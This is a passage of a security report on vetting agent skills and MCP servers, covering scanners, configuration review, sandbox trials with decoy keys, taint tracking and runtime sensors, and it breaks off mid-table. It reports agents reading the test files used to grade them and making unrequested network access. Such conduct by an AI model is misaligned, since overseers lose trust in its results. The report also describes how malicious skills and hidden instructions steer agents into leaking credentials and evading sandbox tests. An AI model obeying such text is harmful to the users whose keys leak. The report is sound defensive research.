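In the test by Truong-Le and colleagues, two of the three scanners produced more alerts on average for benign skills than for malicious ones, so a high alert count may not make a skill more suspicious. YARA averaged 105.8 alerts per benign skill and 60.1 per malicious one. OSS-Detect-Backdoor, a Microsoft tool for finding backdoors in software packages, averaged 11.7 and 6.3.

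A few very noisy benign skills inflate these averages, including one with 814 YARA alerts. But the medians don't separate the classes either, at 55 YARA alerts for benign skills and 54.5 for malicious ones. Truong-Le and colleagues also calculated how often a random malicious skill in their development set has more alerts than a random benign one. YARA scored 0.47, OSS-Detect-Backdoor 0.49 and Cisco's scanner 0.72, where 0.5 is chance.

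YARA had high recall, but its flags were useless because the threshold flagged nearly every skill. The best threshold on the development set was 11 alerts, and about three quarters of the test skills in each class had at least 22.

Truong-Le and colleagues didn't test why the alert counts overlap, but three causes are plausible. A large, well-documented skill can trigger more alerts because it has more text to match, while an attack may need only one line. The rules also match operations that legitimate skills need, such as downloading a package or using a key. Finally, YARA and OSS-Detect-Backdoor are general-purpose tools whose rules predate skills, so an attack written in plain prose may not match any of them.

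Projects with more skills are more likely to be flagged, because each skill can trigger an alert. Holzbauer and colleagues found that scanners had flagged 16% of the skills with more than 1,000 installations in public marketplaces, but 61% of the projects behind those skills contained at least one flagged skill. A team that rejected any project with an alert would therefore reject most of the projects behind popular skills.

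Scanners often disagree about which skills are malicious, so switching to a different one would change which skills a team rejects more than it would help identify the malicious ones. On the marketplaces, flag rates ranged from 3.8% to 41.9% depending on the scanner. Five tools examined the same 27,111 skills and flagged 8,402, but only one tool flagged 6,032 of those, and all five flagged just 33. A skill that several scanners flag may still be harmless, since scanners can share a bad rule.

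Alerts are more useful for showing reviewers which lines to read than as a total count. A single alert about code that uploads the credentials file deserves attention, while a hundred matches on ordinary library calls do not.

### Reading the configuration

Configuration determines what the agent is allowed to do. A rule that lets the agent read the credentials file doesn't mean the agent has ever opened that file or would open it while writing release notes. Kapner and colleagues separate three claims that are easy to confuse: that a setting exists, that the software gives it a particular meaning, and that a running agent uses it. Reading the configuration file establishes the first. The second requires the software's documentation, and the third requires runtime evidence.

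To see how broad *permissions* are in practice, Kapner and colleagues scanned 2,660 public repositories that contained an assembled agent setup. In 67 of them (2.5%), the settings pre-approved very broad commands, such as any Python program. In 101 (3.8%), a skill requested similarly broad approval for its own tools. Either kind of rule might let the release-notes skill run a script that reads the keys without a permission prompt.

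Determining what a permission allows can be hard. Kapner and colleagues' scanner initially treated permission to use `find`, a file-search program, as permission to run anything, because `find` can start other programs. But according to Claude Code's documentation, a general approval of `find` doesn't cover that use. The team's second program, written to check the scanner, contained the same error and so didn't catch it. Correcting the mistake removed 62 findings. What a setting does can also change between versions. One that skips permission prompts stopped working at project level in a later version of Claude Code. A configuration scanner therefore has to interpret a file according to the version of the harness that will read it.

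*Tool descriptions* are configuration that the model reads. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in 2024. Programs that offer tools this way, called MCP servers, include descriptions of what each tool does, and hostile instructions in those descriptions can steer the model. *AgentBound* (2025) cites an earlier study that scanned 73 MCP servers and found such instructions in 5% of them, or about four servers, which is too few for a reliable rate.

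A reviewer should read the permissions for all the tools together. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that someone who manipulates an agent gains the combined abilities of all its loaded tools. For example, a tool that can read any file and another that can contact any address can together leak secret keys, though neither could do so alone. The catalogue also describes how permissions accumulate when developers add them for new features and don't remove them when those features are dropped.

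The *network allowlist*, which names the addresses an agent may contact, and the *credentials in reach* limit how bad the outcome could be. The check for credentials has to include the skill's own files, because Holzbauer and colleagues found 12 working credentials in published skills, including keys to AI services and databases.

A *version pin* fixes which release of a package the agent will use. Kapner and colleagues found that 260 setups, 24.5% of those with MCP configuration, named an MCP package without a version, so the same configuration file could start different code after an update. Pinning a package does not fix the versions of its dependencies, so the team also needs a lockfile, which records the exact version of each one.

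A *file hash* is a short value computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. Comparing hashes shows whether a skill is still the one the developer approved, though not whether that version was safe. Some marketplaces link to skills on GitHub instead of storing copies, so a skill can change after approval. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills whose links led to seven abandoned repositories that a stranger could have taken over. Comparing each skill's hash with one recorded at approval would reveal any change a new owner made to the skill.

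Finding all the configuration can be difficult. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found that most applications define their servers in files but share no naming convention. The name mcp.json appeared in only 30.7% of the projects that used files. Some projects (8.8%) used a database alongside files, so a scan of the project folder would miss some of their servers.

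### Settings on live servers

Published configuration may also differ from what is running, because operators update servers, wrap them in other software and change their settings. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, therefore contacted MCP servers on the public internet directly, which makes the results runtime evidence about configuration. Of 414 servers tested, 91.8% did not use OAuth, a common standard for granting access to a service. Some of those servers may still have restricted access, since the protocol treats OAuth as optional and a server can check callers in other ways. The servers also offered 687 tools that could run system commands without access controls, which is more direct evidence of exposure.

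Any such inventory goes out of date quickly. Padilla confirmed 464 servers in one round of measurements, and 41.6% of them had disappeared three days later.

*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) reports a related fault, insecure authorization, in 46.4% of 6,137 MCP servers. This fault can let one caller benefit from access granted to another. A team could read every permission in its own agent's settings and still miss it, because the fault is in how the server handles requests.

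### What speaks for inspecting first

Speed is the clearest advantage. SkillsMetric processed 142 skills per second, or about 16 minutes for the whole collection of 138,133. The language models that Truong-Le and colleagues used took a median of 320 seconds to judge one skill from its contents. The two systems ran on different hardware and did very different amounts of work, but the gap is wide enough to justify running the fast checks on everything and the slow ones on a selection. Chen and colleagues estimate that sending only the doubtful cases, about 2%, to a language model would cut the cost about fiftyfold.

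Fixed rules are also more repeatable than language models. The same scanner should give the same alerts on the same files, so another team can check a finding or measure the effect of changing a rule. Kapner and colleagues' second program reproduced 8,435 of the 8,547 findings on which it could reach a result. They also discovered that their archived scans came from two builds of the scanner with the same version number, so the exact build is worth recording.

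Reading a package doesn't execute it. Wang and colleagues processed thousands of malicious skills as plain data, without running any scripts or opening any links. Reading is less safe when a language model does it, because the package may contain instructions written to mislead the model. Uploading a private skill to a public scanning service also discloses its contents.

Finally, the team gets the findings before the agent runs, when they are still easy to act on. It can decline the skill, ask the author about a line, pin a package or narrow a permission. The last two don't require the team to decide whether the skill is safe.

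## Running a component in a sandbox before trusting it

A scan of the release-notes skill may find code that opens the credentials file and code that makes web requests. To find out whether the skill sends the keys anywhere, the team can run it on a machine that holds only fake keys. If the skill sends them, the evidence is stronger than anything a scan could provide, because the team has a record of the harmful behavior itself. If nothing happens, the team learns much less, since the trial may not have reached the harmful step.

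### Setting up a trial run

A basic trial has five steps:

1. *Isolate the skill.* The team starts a disposable container, an environment separated from the rest of the computer, with no real credentials and no route into company systems.
2. *Plant decoys.* Fake keys go where real ones would normally be. If each key is different, the team can trace one that turns up in outgoing traffic to the file it came from.
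3. *Give the agent a task.* The request has to match the skill's description, or the agent may never load the skill. Here the team could ask for release notes on a sample project.
4. *Record the effects.* Sensors log file changes, new processes and network connections, much as they would on a live system.
5. *Judge the effects.* A person or a program compares them with what the task required.

Liu and colleagues followed roughly this procedure for the 4,287 suspicious skills in their marketplace study. To trigger more of each skill's behaviour, they started it through its documented entry points and had a language model write a typical, an unusual and an adversarial request for it. They ran each skill three to five times with different inputs.

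### What the marketplace trials found

| Stage | Skills |
|---|---|
| Collected from two registries | 98,380 |
| Matched a static pattern and went into the sandbox | 4,287 |
| Triggered at least one runtime indicator | 762 |
| Confirmed as malicious by reviewers | 157 |
| Triggered an indicator but not confirmed | 605 |

The runtime indicators were a fake key leaving the container, unexplained network connections, the decoding of content that revealed hidden functions, and unexpected use of administrator rights. Two researchers then independently examined the logs and code of all 762 skills. They confirmed a skill as malicious only if both judged it at least probably malicious.

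About four in five of the flagged skills failed this test. Most of the 605 were legitimate tools, such as penetration-testing programs, credential managers and diagnostic tools, and a smaller group contained dormant or unfinished code. The sandbox records of these skills may still have been accurate. A credential manager does read credentials, but a record of that event doesn't show whether the user wanted it to.

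The count of 157 is a lower bound because most skills never ran and each run stopped after sixty seconds. Some skills may also have detected that the container was a test, and the trials couldn't expose an attack that stores something in one session and uses it in a later one. Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 unconfirmed candidates by hand and found such attacks in 1.9% of them, which would be about 78 skills if the same rate held across all 4,130.

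It is much less clear how far the true number exceeds 157. The same review classed 93.2% of the sample as dormant malware, which would imply more than 3,800 additional malicious skills. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the 605. If most of those were legitimate tools, they alone would make up at least 7.3% of the unconfirmed candidates, but the hand review classed only 4.9% of the sample as legitimate tools. Sampling error could explain the gap, but only if almost none of the 3,525 candidates that triggered no indicator were harmless. Reviewers also assigned the dormant label by reading code that did nothing in the trial, so the label has the same weaknesses as other static evidence.

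The 157 cases look fairly solid. The registries removed all of them after Liu and colleagues reported them, although a registry has little reason to keep a skill that security researchers have called malicious. The study also reports a precision of 99.6% for the whole procedure, but the test was easy because its malicious skills came from the 157 that the procedure had already confirmed, and its benign skills had matched no static pattern. The confirmed skills are also less varied than you might expect from 157 cases, because a single publisher produced 85 of them from one template.

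### Following a secret through the run

A search of outgoing traffic may miss a decoy key if a script compresses or encodes it first. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillDetonate, a system that uses taint tracking to solve this problem. SkillDetonate runs the skill in a single agent session and follows the data from the file to the network.

SkillDetonate first replaces secrets with markers, so no real secret enters the sandbox or can leak from it. A layer between the sandbox and its files returns a marker such as "#data1" when a process tries to read a file on the team's list of sensitive files. The skill's own files remain readable, and other files outside its folder appear not to exist.

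SkillDetonate then builds a graph from kernel events. Each file and each process is a node, and each read or write connects two nodes. A process that reads a marked file receives a label, and so does every file that it writes afterwards. Suppose one script in the release-notes skill reads the credentials and saves them in compressed form, and a second script uploads the compressed file. The uploaded bytes look nothing like the marker, but the graph contains an unbroken path:

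*credentials file → first script → compressed file → second script → outside address*

A single process might also read, encode and send the key without writing a file in between. SkillDetonate covers this case by labelling values inside the process.

Kernel events can't show what happens to a key inside the model's context. An agent might read the credentials file and copy a key into a command many steps later, and no chain of files would connect the read to the command. The markers also solve this problem, because the model receives only "#data1". If that text appears in a later command, it must have come from the credentials file.

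A skill can also write new instruction files while it runs. SkillDetonate passes these to the same agent session, so the trial covers instructions that didn't exist when the team installed the skill.

Finally, SkillDetonate checks the recorded effects against two policies:

- *Confidentiality:* data from a sensitive file must not reach an outside address that the team hasn't approved.
- *Integrity:* once the agent has read the skill, it may write only to approved folders. Installing or running a program from an untrusted source is also a violation.

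The team has to configure both. If it forgets to approve the folder where release notes belong, a harmless skill will violate the integrity policy the first time it works as intended. The verdict does not depend on the agent's assessment of the skill, which is useful because a skill's instructions can mislead the agent.

The labels follow data, so they miss a skill that reveals information about the keys only through its behaviour. The markers make such a leak even harder to detect, because the skill never finds any keys. A script that checks a key's format before using it may also stop when it receives a marker.

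### How well SkillDetonate works on unaltered skills

Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on SkillJect, a benchmark of skills with inserted harmful instructions, and on malicious skills found in public registries. They compared it with Cisco's scanner and with the same agent simply asked whether a skill was malicious. These are the results for skills that nobody had modified to avoid detection:

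| Detector | Benchmark malicious flagged | Wild malicious flagged | Benign flagged | Average time per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillDetonate | 98.0% | 87.6% | 2% | 153 seconds |
| Cisco's scanner | 64.0% | 98.6% | 2% | 21 seconds |
| Agent asked for a verdict | 55.3% | 84.1% | 0% | 38 seconds |

Cisco's scanner did better than SkillDetonate on the wild skills, in about a seventh of the time. This is probably because those skills are so similar. They come from a collection in *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which found that 86.3% of its 703 wild skills use the same trick of telling the agent to install a fake prerequisite. Two accounts had published 81% of them. A scanner with a rule that matches this campaign will catch most of the collection but may do much worse on the next campaign. SkillDetonate's advantage is clearer on the benchmark, and on disguised skills,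 where the scanner's recall drops sharply.

The 87.6% recall for skills found in the wild also leaves out 81 skills whose harmful effect Ji and colleagues couldn't reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. They consider this estimate conservative because the exclusions had technical causes. But a team has to decide about every skill it is offered, including those its sandbox can't run. If the 81 count as misses, recall falls to about 78%.

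The 2% false positive rate is even less certain, because it comes from a single false alarm in a test of only 50 unaltered benign skills.

Ji and colleagues also measured what taint tracking contributes by switching it off. Averaged over unaltered and disguised skills, the false positive rate rose from 2% to 16%, while recall barely changed, from 96.7% to 95.8%. The system still caught most harmful skills because they performed suspicious actions. But many benign skills also read a sensitive file or open a network connection, and without taint labels the system couldn't determine whether data had passed from one to the other. Labels let the system check, for example, whether the benign release-notes skill, which uses a key and fetches a template from elsewhere, sent anything from the credentials file to the template's address.

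### Running the same task with and without the skill

Taint tracking shows where data went, but it doesn't show whether the skill caused it to go there. An agent asked for release notes might read the credentials file even without the skill. *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a controlled experiment. Its system, also called SkillSentry, runs the same task with and without the skill, in each case both with and without a decoy in the environment. The agent and the rest of the starting state stay the same in all four runs.

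For the release-notes skill, the four runs might produce these effects:

| | Without the skill | With the skill |
|---|---|---|
| No decoy key | Reads the change history | Reads the change history, fetches a template |
| Decoy key present | Reads the change history | Reads the change history, fetches a template, uploads the key |

The agent reads the change history in every run, so SkillSentry doesn't attribute the reading to the skill. The skill causes the template download, which happens whether or not there is a key. The upload happens only when both the skill and the decoy are present, and writing release notes doesn't require an upload, so it is the only effect in the table that counts against the skill. A single difference could still be due to chance, as in the secrecy tests with different keys, so the team should repeat the comparison.

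SkillSentry reads the package to decide what to test. It uses the description to identify which files and operations the advertised task needs, then looks for code or instructions that might go beyond those needs. For each suspected excess, it writes a test that specifies the trigger, the expected action and the evidence that would show the action had finished. A language model simulates the environment and adds only the decoy the test calls for.

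To report a finding, SkillSentry requires a completed effect that appears only with the skill, can be explained by the package's contents, and isn't required for the advertised task. Failed commands and the agent's own account of events are not enough. If a test can't reach the behaviour in question, SkillSentry returns "unresolved" instead of treating the skill as safe.

One of the skills SkillSentry caught, `oura-briefing`, was supposed to delete temporary files only after the user confirmed. SkillSentry put decoy files in the folder and gave no confirmation. The files disappeared in the run with the skill and remained in the run without it, and repeating the test gave the same result. This is good evidence that the skill caused the deletion, but it doesn't show that the developer intended harm, because forgetting to write the confirmation check would have had the same effect.

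Li, Ying and colleagues compared SkillSentry with several ways of inspecting skills without running them. Skill Vetter, the strongest of these overall, is a set of instructions that an agent follows to review a package.

| Detector | SkillTrustBench: malicious flagged | SkillTrustBench: benign flagged | MalSkillBench: malicious flagged | MalSkillBench: benign flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSentry | 96.1% | 4.2% | 94.7% | 2.3% |
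| Skill Vetter | 97.5% | 49.5% | 98.7% | 3.9% |
| Cisco's scanner with a language model | 97.0% | 53.7% | 96.2% | 38.8% |

On SkillTrustBench, SkillSentry greatly reduced false alarms at almost the same recall. On MalSkillBench, Skill Vetter caught more malicious skills with only slightly more false alarms, so running the skills brought little benefit there. This is surprising because MalSkillBench should favour sandbox methods. Guo and colleagues generated 3,214 of its 3,944 malicious skills and included those only after harm had occurred in a sandbox run. SkillSentry also flagged 99.5% of a third collection, but false alarms can't be measured on that collection because it contains no benign skills.

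The comparison with the no-skill run partly explains the low false positive rate. Removing it raised the average rate on the two mixed benchmarks from 3.2% to 10%. Dropping the requirement that an effect be complete instead raised it to 34%. These figures are rough, since most of the rates in this part of the study are multiples of 4%, which would fit about 25 skills per class.

SkillSentry took about two minutes per skill on SkillTrustBench, similar to SkillDetonate, but it used about 188,000 input tokens per skill, compared with roughly 14,000 for SkillDetonate.

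### When the agent declines the harmful step

Ji and colleagues classified every malicious skill that SkillDetonate missed. In most cases the agent read the harmful instruction but did not carry it out, so there was no effect to record. These skills would still be dangerous with an agent that complied.

Attacks written as prose are particularly likely to fail in a sandbox. When Guo and colleagues built their benchmark, 94.5% of the attacks in code passed the sandbox check, compared with 75.8% of those written as instructions. Some of the failed attacks may have been badly constructed, but an instruction, unlike code, also needs a model that follows it.

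The choice of test agent therefore has a large effect on what a trial reveals. Zhuang and colleagues ran their 91 malicious tasks with different models, both in a minimal harness and in commercial ones:

| Test agent | Harm occurred | Agent refused | Neither, or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, minimal harness | 75 | 5 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku, Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 16 |
| Claude Haiku, minimal harness | 27 | 1 | 63 |
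| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, minimal harness | 17 | 30 | 44 |

A team that tested these skills in the minimal harness would have observed harm in only 17 of them with Sonnet, but in 75 with Kimi. The harness also mattered a great deal. With Haiku, harm occurred in 27 tasks in the minimal harness and 72 in the other. Many of Haiku's runs in the minimal harness were inconclusive, so failed tests may explain part of the gap.

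The cautious agent that a team wants in production is therefore a poor choice for trial runs. Ji and colleagues suggest training a special test agent that follows every instruction it reads. This agent would show what a skill can cause, which is what the team needs to know when it doesn't know who will use the skill or with which model. If the team will only ever use one agent, it should test with that agent too.

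A refusal is also useful evidence. Each of Sonnet's 56 refusals in Claude Code points to an instruction that a reviewer can read, though it doesn't show that the skill would have caused harm.

### When a needed service is absent

Some harmful steps depend on something outside the skill. Ji and colleagues found skills in the wild that did nothing because a server had gone offline or because the sandbox lacked an account or key the skill needed. The record of such a run can look the same as a harmless skill's.

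Strict isolation makes this more common. Liu and colleagues recorded outgoing traffic but didn't forward it, which protected outsiders from attacks launched in the sandbox. But a skill that had to download its harmful code would have received nothing to run. SkillDetonate lets connections through, so a live server can respond. This reveals more behaviour but carries more risk, even though the sandbox holds no real secrets. A simulated service can be a compromise if the simulation is good enough for the skill to continue.

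Reading the code first helps the team decide what to supply in the sandbox. When Li, Ying and colleagues removed static analysis from SkillSentry and ran skills on general tasks, recall fell to 8% on SkillTrustBench and 4% on MalSkillBench. Every skill it flagged was malicious, but the tasks rarely met the conditions that trigger the harmful behaviour. Undirected runs don't always do this badly. SkillDetonate did far better without tests tailored to each skill, although it was tested on different skills and SkillSentry requires more evidence before flagging one. Still, if a scan shows that a script looks for a cloud credentials file, the team can easily put a decoy there before the trial.

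### When time runs out

A longer trial gives slow behaviour more time to appear, but it reduces the number of skills a team can test in a day. Malware analysts face the same trade-off. *Does every second count?* (Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues, 2021) studied how malware's behaviour in a sandbox changes over time, to find the shortest run that gives enough information to classify a sample. According to *MLRan* (2025), a study of ransomware, the 2021 paper found that 98% of the basic blocks that ran did so within the first two minutes. A basic block is a stretch of code that runs from start to finish without branching. *MLRan* adopted a two-minute limit because of this finding.

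Even for ordinary malware, the 98% covers only code that ran during the trial. Code waiting for a certain date or a second session isn't counted, so two minutes could reveal less than 98% of the harmful behaviour. The time needed also depends on how much the monitoring slows the program. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021) cites the same result but ran each sample for five minutes, because with its sensors running, that was equivalent to about two minutes and twenty seconds of normal execution.

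Agents need even more time because they repeatedly wait for a model to respond. A harmful script might finish in a second but start only after the agent has read the project, drafted the notes and called several tools. SkillDetonate's average of 153 seconds per skill is two and a half times the limit that Liu and colleagues used. Ji and colleagues allowed up to 900 seconds, and timeouts accounted for only a small share of their misses. For skills, running the trial until the agent finishes the task would make more sense than stopping it after a fixed number of seconds. A generous time limit could serve as a backstop, and the team should record any run that reaches it as unfinished.

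## Placing sensors on a working agent: tool logs, operating system and network

After the trial, the release-notes skill runs on a developer's machine with the real credentials file. The team can record its actions in the harness, at a gateway between the harness and its outside tools, in the kernel, or on the network. The same action produces a different record at each position, and at some positions it may produce none.

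### One file read, four records

Suppose the agent calls a tool to read the file /data/r.txt. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) gives examples of what a control in the harness, at a gateway or in the kernel could inspect. The network row below describes an ordinary flow record, a connection summary that a router or firewall can produce.

| Position | Record of the read | What it identifies | What it leaves out |
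|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | `read_file(path="/data/r.txt")` and the turn of the conversation | Tool, file, session | Actions of any program that the tool starts |
| Gateway | A request containing `read_file`, the path and transport headers | Tool, file | Anything that doesn't pass through the gateway |
| Kernel | `openat` on `/data/r.txt`, with the process and its parent | File, process | Tool, session, purpose |
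| Network | Nothing if the tool runs locally; otherwise times, addresses and byte counts | Address of the tool's server | Tool, file, contents |

`openat` is the request a Linux program makes to open a file. The gateway row applies when the tool runs on a separate server behind the gateway. If the harness opens the file itself, the gateway has nothing to record.

Even a local read usually leads to network traffic, because the harness passes the file's contents to the model. If the model runs on a provider's server, the contents go there with the next request. A flow record would show the same kind of connection to the provider as after every other step. If the agent had read the credentials file this way, the keys would have left the machine over an approved connection. The team's rule about unapproved addresses doesn't cover this case, so the team has to decide separately whether the provider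 may receive the keys.

### What the harness log contains

Many harness logs are *traces*, which are trees of timed steps called *spans*. The span for a user's request might contain a span for each model request and each tool call, with its start time, duration and outcome. The tree shows which request led to which tool call, and none of the other three positions records that directly.

Products have used different formats for these traces. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains common formats for monitoring data, is developing shared conventions for AI systems. Its *AI Agent Observability* explains that some agent frameworks have built-in recording while others depend on outside tools, and that the conventions should unify how both kinds report data.

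OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specifies the record of a tool call:

- the type of operation, which is required;
- the tool's name, which is recommended;
- an identifier for the call, and the tool's type and description, if they are available;
- the type of error, if the call failed;
- the arguments and the result, only if the operator chooses to record them.

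A file's path is an argument, so the default settings don't record it. A record of the agent reading the credentials file therefore differs from a record of it reading the change history only in the time and identifier. To detect access to the keys, a team has to turn on argument recording.

These fields are optional because they may contain sensitive information. The messages exchanged with the model are optional too, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* warns that they are likely to include personal data. An earlier version, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, requires software that records prompts to let operators turn the recording off, partly because of the amount of data involved. The record of the agent as a whole can include a conversation identifier, which lets a team group activity by session without storing the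 conversation.

The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026) lists additions or revisions in each release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. A detection rule that searches for the old name could stop matching after an update without producing an error. Two agents in the same company may also use different names, because OpenTelemetry tells existing software to keep its old format unless the operator opts in to the new one. The conventions moved to their own repository in June 2026, according to Datadog's *Open Source Hub*, and TrueFoundry (2026) reports that this repository had no official release as of August 21. A team can already use the conventions but should retest its detection rules whenever it updates the harness.

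The log also doesn't record what happens inside a tool call, which can be a lot. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checked seven titles in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. The agent's log contained one action, a short piece of code, while the system records showed 35 connections to Crossref.

### Recording events in the kernel

Kernel events come from *system calls*, the requests a program makes when it needs the kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network. Scripts have to make these requests too, so a kernel sensor can record their actions as well as the harness's.

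On Linux, many such sensors use *eBPF*, a technology for running small programs inside the kernel. It works roughly like this:

1. An administrator loads a small program that records, for example, each attempt to open a file.
2. The kernel checks that the program will finish and will use memory safely, and rejects it otherwise.
3. The kernel attaches the program to a *hook*, a point that it passes through whenever it handles that kind of request.
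4. Each time a process reaches the hook, the small program runs and can send a record to ordinary monitoring software.

A team can use a kernel sensor without modifying the agent or the skill. But the sensor records only the kinds of event its hooks cover, so two kernel sensors on the same machine can produce quite different records.

The events still don't include the conversation that led to them. If a command shell starts a Python process that opens the credentials file, the record doesn't show whether the developer or the agent was using the shell.

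### How AgentSight links model traffic to system events

The AgentSight system (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to collect this missing context from outside the harness. It records the agent's system calls and its exchanges with the model. The exchanges are encrypted on the network, so AgentSight attaches probes to the encryption library on the agent's machine to copy outgoing text before encryption and incoming text after decryption.

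AgentSight then links the two kinds of record in three ways:

- *Process ancestry.* It follows each new process back to the program that started it, so it can attribute a script's actions to the agent.
- *Timing.* It looks for system events within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a response from the model.
- *Matching text.* It checks whether a file name, address or command in the model's response also appears in a later system call.

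Suppose the model's tool call runs the release-notes script, and the script opens the credentials file. Process ancestry links the file access to the agent, but text matching doesn't, because the tool call names the script and not the file. Together, these results suggest that the decision to open the file came from the script's code rather than from the model, which helps in deciding whether to remove the skill.

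Zheng and colleagues write that the three methods together definitively establish cause and effect. That claim seems too strong, because two events can occur within half a second of each other by coincidence, and a slow script may act long after the half-second window. Process ancestry is more reliable, but it shows only which program started another, not why.

Following process ancestry also reduces noise. AgentSight filters events in the kernel, so only those from the agent and its descendant processes reach the monitoring software. A second language model then checks the linked records for behaviour that doesn't fit the task.

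The reported cost in time is low. Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three tasks:

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 seconds | 132.33 seconds | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 seconds | 23.64 seconds | 4.9% |
| Compiling the repository | 92.40 seconds | 92.72 seconds | 0.4% |

The average slowdown was 2.9%, but each figure comes from only three runs with the sensor and three without. In Bühler and colleagues' timing tests, the standard deviation of running times over ten runs of the same task was between 7% and 85% of the median, so a difference of a few percent could easily be chance. The results still make a large slowdown unlikely.

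Zheng and colleagues also present three case studies. In one, hidden instructions on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task. In another, an agent kept repeating a web search with the same incorrect arguments, and the second model identified the loop. In the third, six coding agents delayed one another by competing for the same files. These cases show that the linked records can be enough for a diagnosis, but the study reports no detection or false alarm rates, so it's unclear how often AgentSight would miss an attack or flag harmless work.

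### Checking whole runs with fixed rules

AgentSpy doesn't use a language model to judge what happened. It runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine and records the system calls of the agent and every program it starts. For its security analysis, it checks these calls against fixed rules, which cover:

- reading credentials and other secrets;
- changing or deleting files outside the agent's workspace;
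- running programs from untrusted locations, or gaining extra privileges;
- contacting hosts that aren't on an approved list.

Each rule needs only one system call to raise an alert. The alert includes the rule and the process involved, so an analyst can check it directly. The rules refer to the operating system and not to any particular skill, so a team can apply them to any task. Unlike the taint tracking in SkillDetonate, the rules don't establish whether data from a sensitive file reached the network.

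Bühler and colleagues tested the rules on five attacks, each hidden in a script that came with a skill. They ran each task five times with an instruction to use the script and five times without that instruction.

| Runs | Number | Runs with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction present, harmful script ran | 18 | 14 |
| Instruction present, harmful script didn't run | 7 | 0 |
| Instruction removed | 25 | 0 |

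The rules caught every completed attack that stole data, destroyed files, disrupted the machine or installed malware. The four attacks they missed were all runs of the same backdoor. It changed a setting inside the workspace, where the agent was allowed to write, and would have done harm only in a later step. None of the rules covered that change, so lowering an alarm threshold wouldn't have helped.

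The 50 runs repeat only five attacks, so these figures are less precise than the number of runs might suggest. Recall is 78% mostly because the rules catch four of the five. With no alerts in 32 runs, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 9%, even if we treat the runs as independent. The tasks also needed little from outside the workspace, whereas a legitimate release-notes skill that needs a key would trigger the rule on credentials unless the team made an exception.

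System records can also reveal problems that aren't attacks. In a separate study, Bühler and colleagues examined 88 task-model pairs in which all three runs had passed the task's tests. In six of them, the agent had read the test files used to grade its work, which the final answers did not show.

AgentSpy didn't slow the agent measurably in any of 12 comparisons. The median time was shorter with monitoring in eight of them, which must be due to random variation. The test could detect only large slowdowns, so it supports much the same conclusion as AgentSight's figures.

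### What a network sensor can read

The *headers* of network packets contain the sender's and recipient's addresses. A flow record combines these addresses with times and byte counts. It can show that the developer's machine sent four kilobytes to a certain address at a certain time, but that address may belong to a cloud company that hosts thousands of unrelated sites.

*Domain lookups* help identify the recipient. Before contacting a site by name, a program normally looks up the site's address in a directory service, and the sensor can record the name. AgentSpy uses lookups recorded by Zeek, a network logger, to replace the addresses in its system records with host names. But a lookup doesn't show that the program sent anything, and some software encrypts its lookups.

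The *payload* is the content of the traffic. If the sensor can read it, the team can search it for a decoy key or a sensitive phrase. But most web traffic is encrypted, which hides the page requested, the text of an upload and the response. The sensor still gets the addresses, timing and approximate amount of data, and often the name of the site. The amount of data is a weak clue that an agent has leaked a credentials file, because such a file is tiny compared with what an agent routinely sends to its model.

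A team can recover the content of encrypted traffic by routing it through a proxy that decrypts and re-encrypts it, or by copying the text before encryption, as AgentSight does. Either method also collects prompts, source code and passwords unrelated to the suspected leak.

### Why an approved list makes network signals clearer

A connection to an unfamiliar host is ambiguous because ordinary agents contact many hosts, which can vary from run to run. Bühler and colleagues ran a citation-checking task three times with the same model. All three runs contacted three scholarly databases, and the third run also contacted another database and two search engines. A detector that flagged any host missing from earlier runs would have raised an alert on the third run, although the agent was only trying to check the citations.

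An allowlist names the hosts the team has approved, so nobody has to judge whether a host looks suspicious. For the release-notes skill, the list might contain only the model's provider and the code-hosting service. A connection to any other host would then break a rule.

The list has to fit the task. On 31 of 77 tasks, the agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra contacted a host other than the model's provider in at least one run. A list containing only the provider would have produced alerts on 40% of these tasks, even though nobody had attacked the agent. A short list works for release notes, but an agent that researches open questions on the web would need a very long list or frequent approvals.

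Bühler and colleagues also looked for network access that the task didn't call for. They found it in 8 of the 88 combinations whose runs had all passed the tests:

| Model | Combinations examined | With unrequested network access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 40 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 27 | 4 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 21 | 2 |

The numbers are too small to rank the models, which also passed different sets of tasks. "Unrequested" doesn't mean harmful, since the eight include extra web searches for citations. Still, a rate of about 9% in successful runs suggests that a team should expect violations of a strict list even without an attacker.

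An upload to an approved destination can still be unsafe. The code-hosting service may be on the list because the team stores its code there, but an outsider can have an account on the same service. An upload to either account would count as approved. To tell the two apart, the team needs the payload or the service's own records.

### How much each position covers

Toyoda and colleagues tried to measure what each position misses. They identified 15 ways an agent can act on its surroundings and eight arrangements of controls. For each arrangement, they worked out which of these actions would have to pass a point where a control could check them.

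| Arrangement | Kinds checked | Kinds blocked outright | Depends on the setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Basic gateway | 1 | 0 | 3 |
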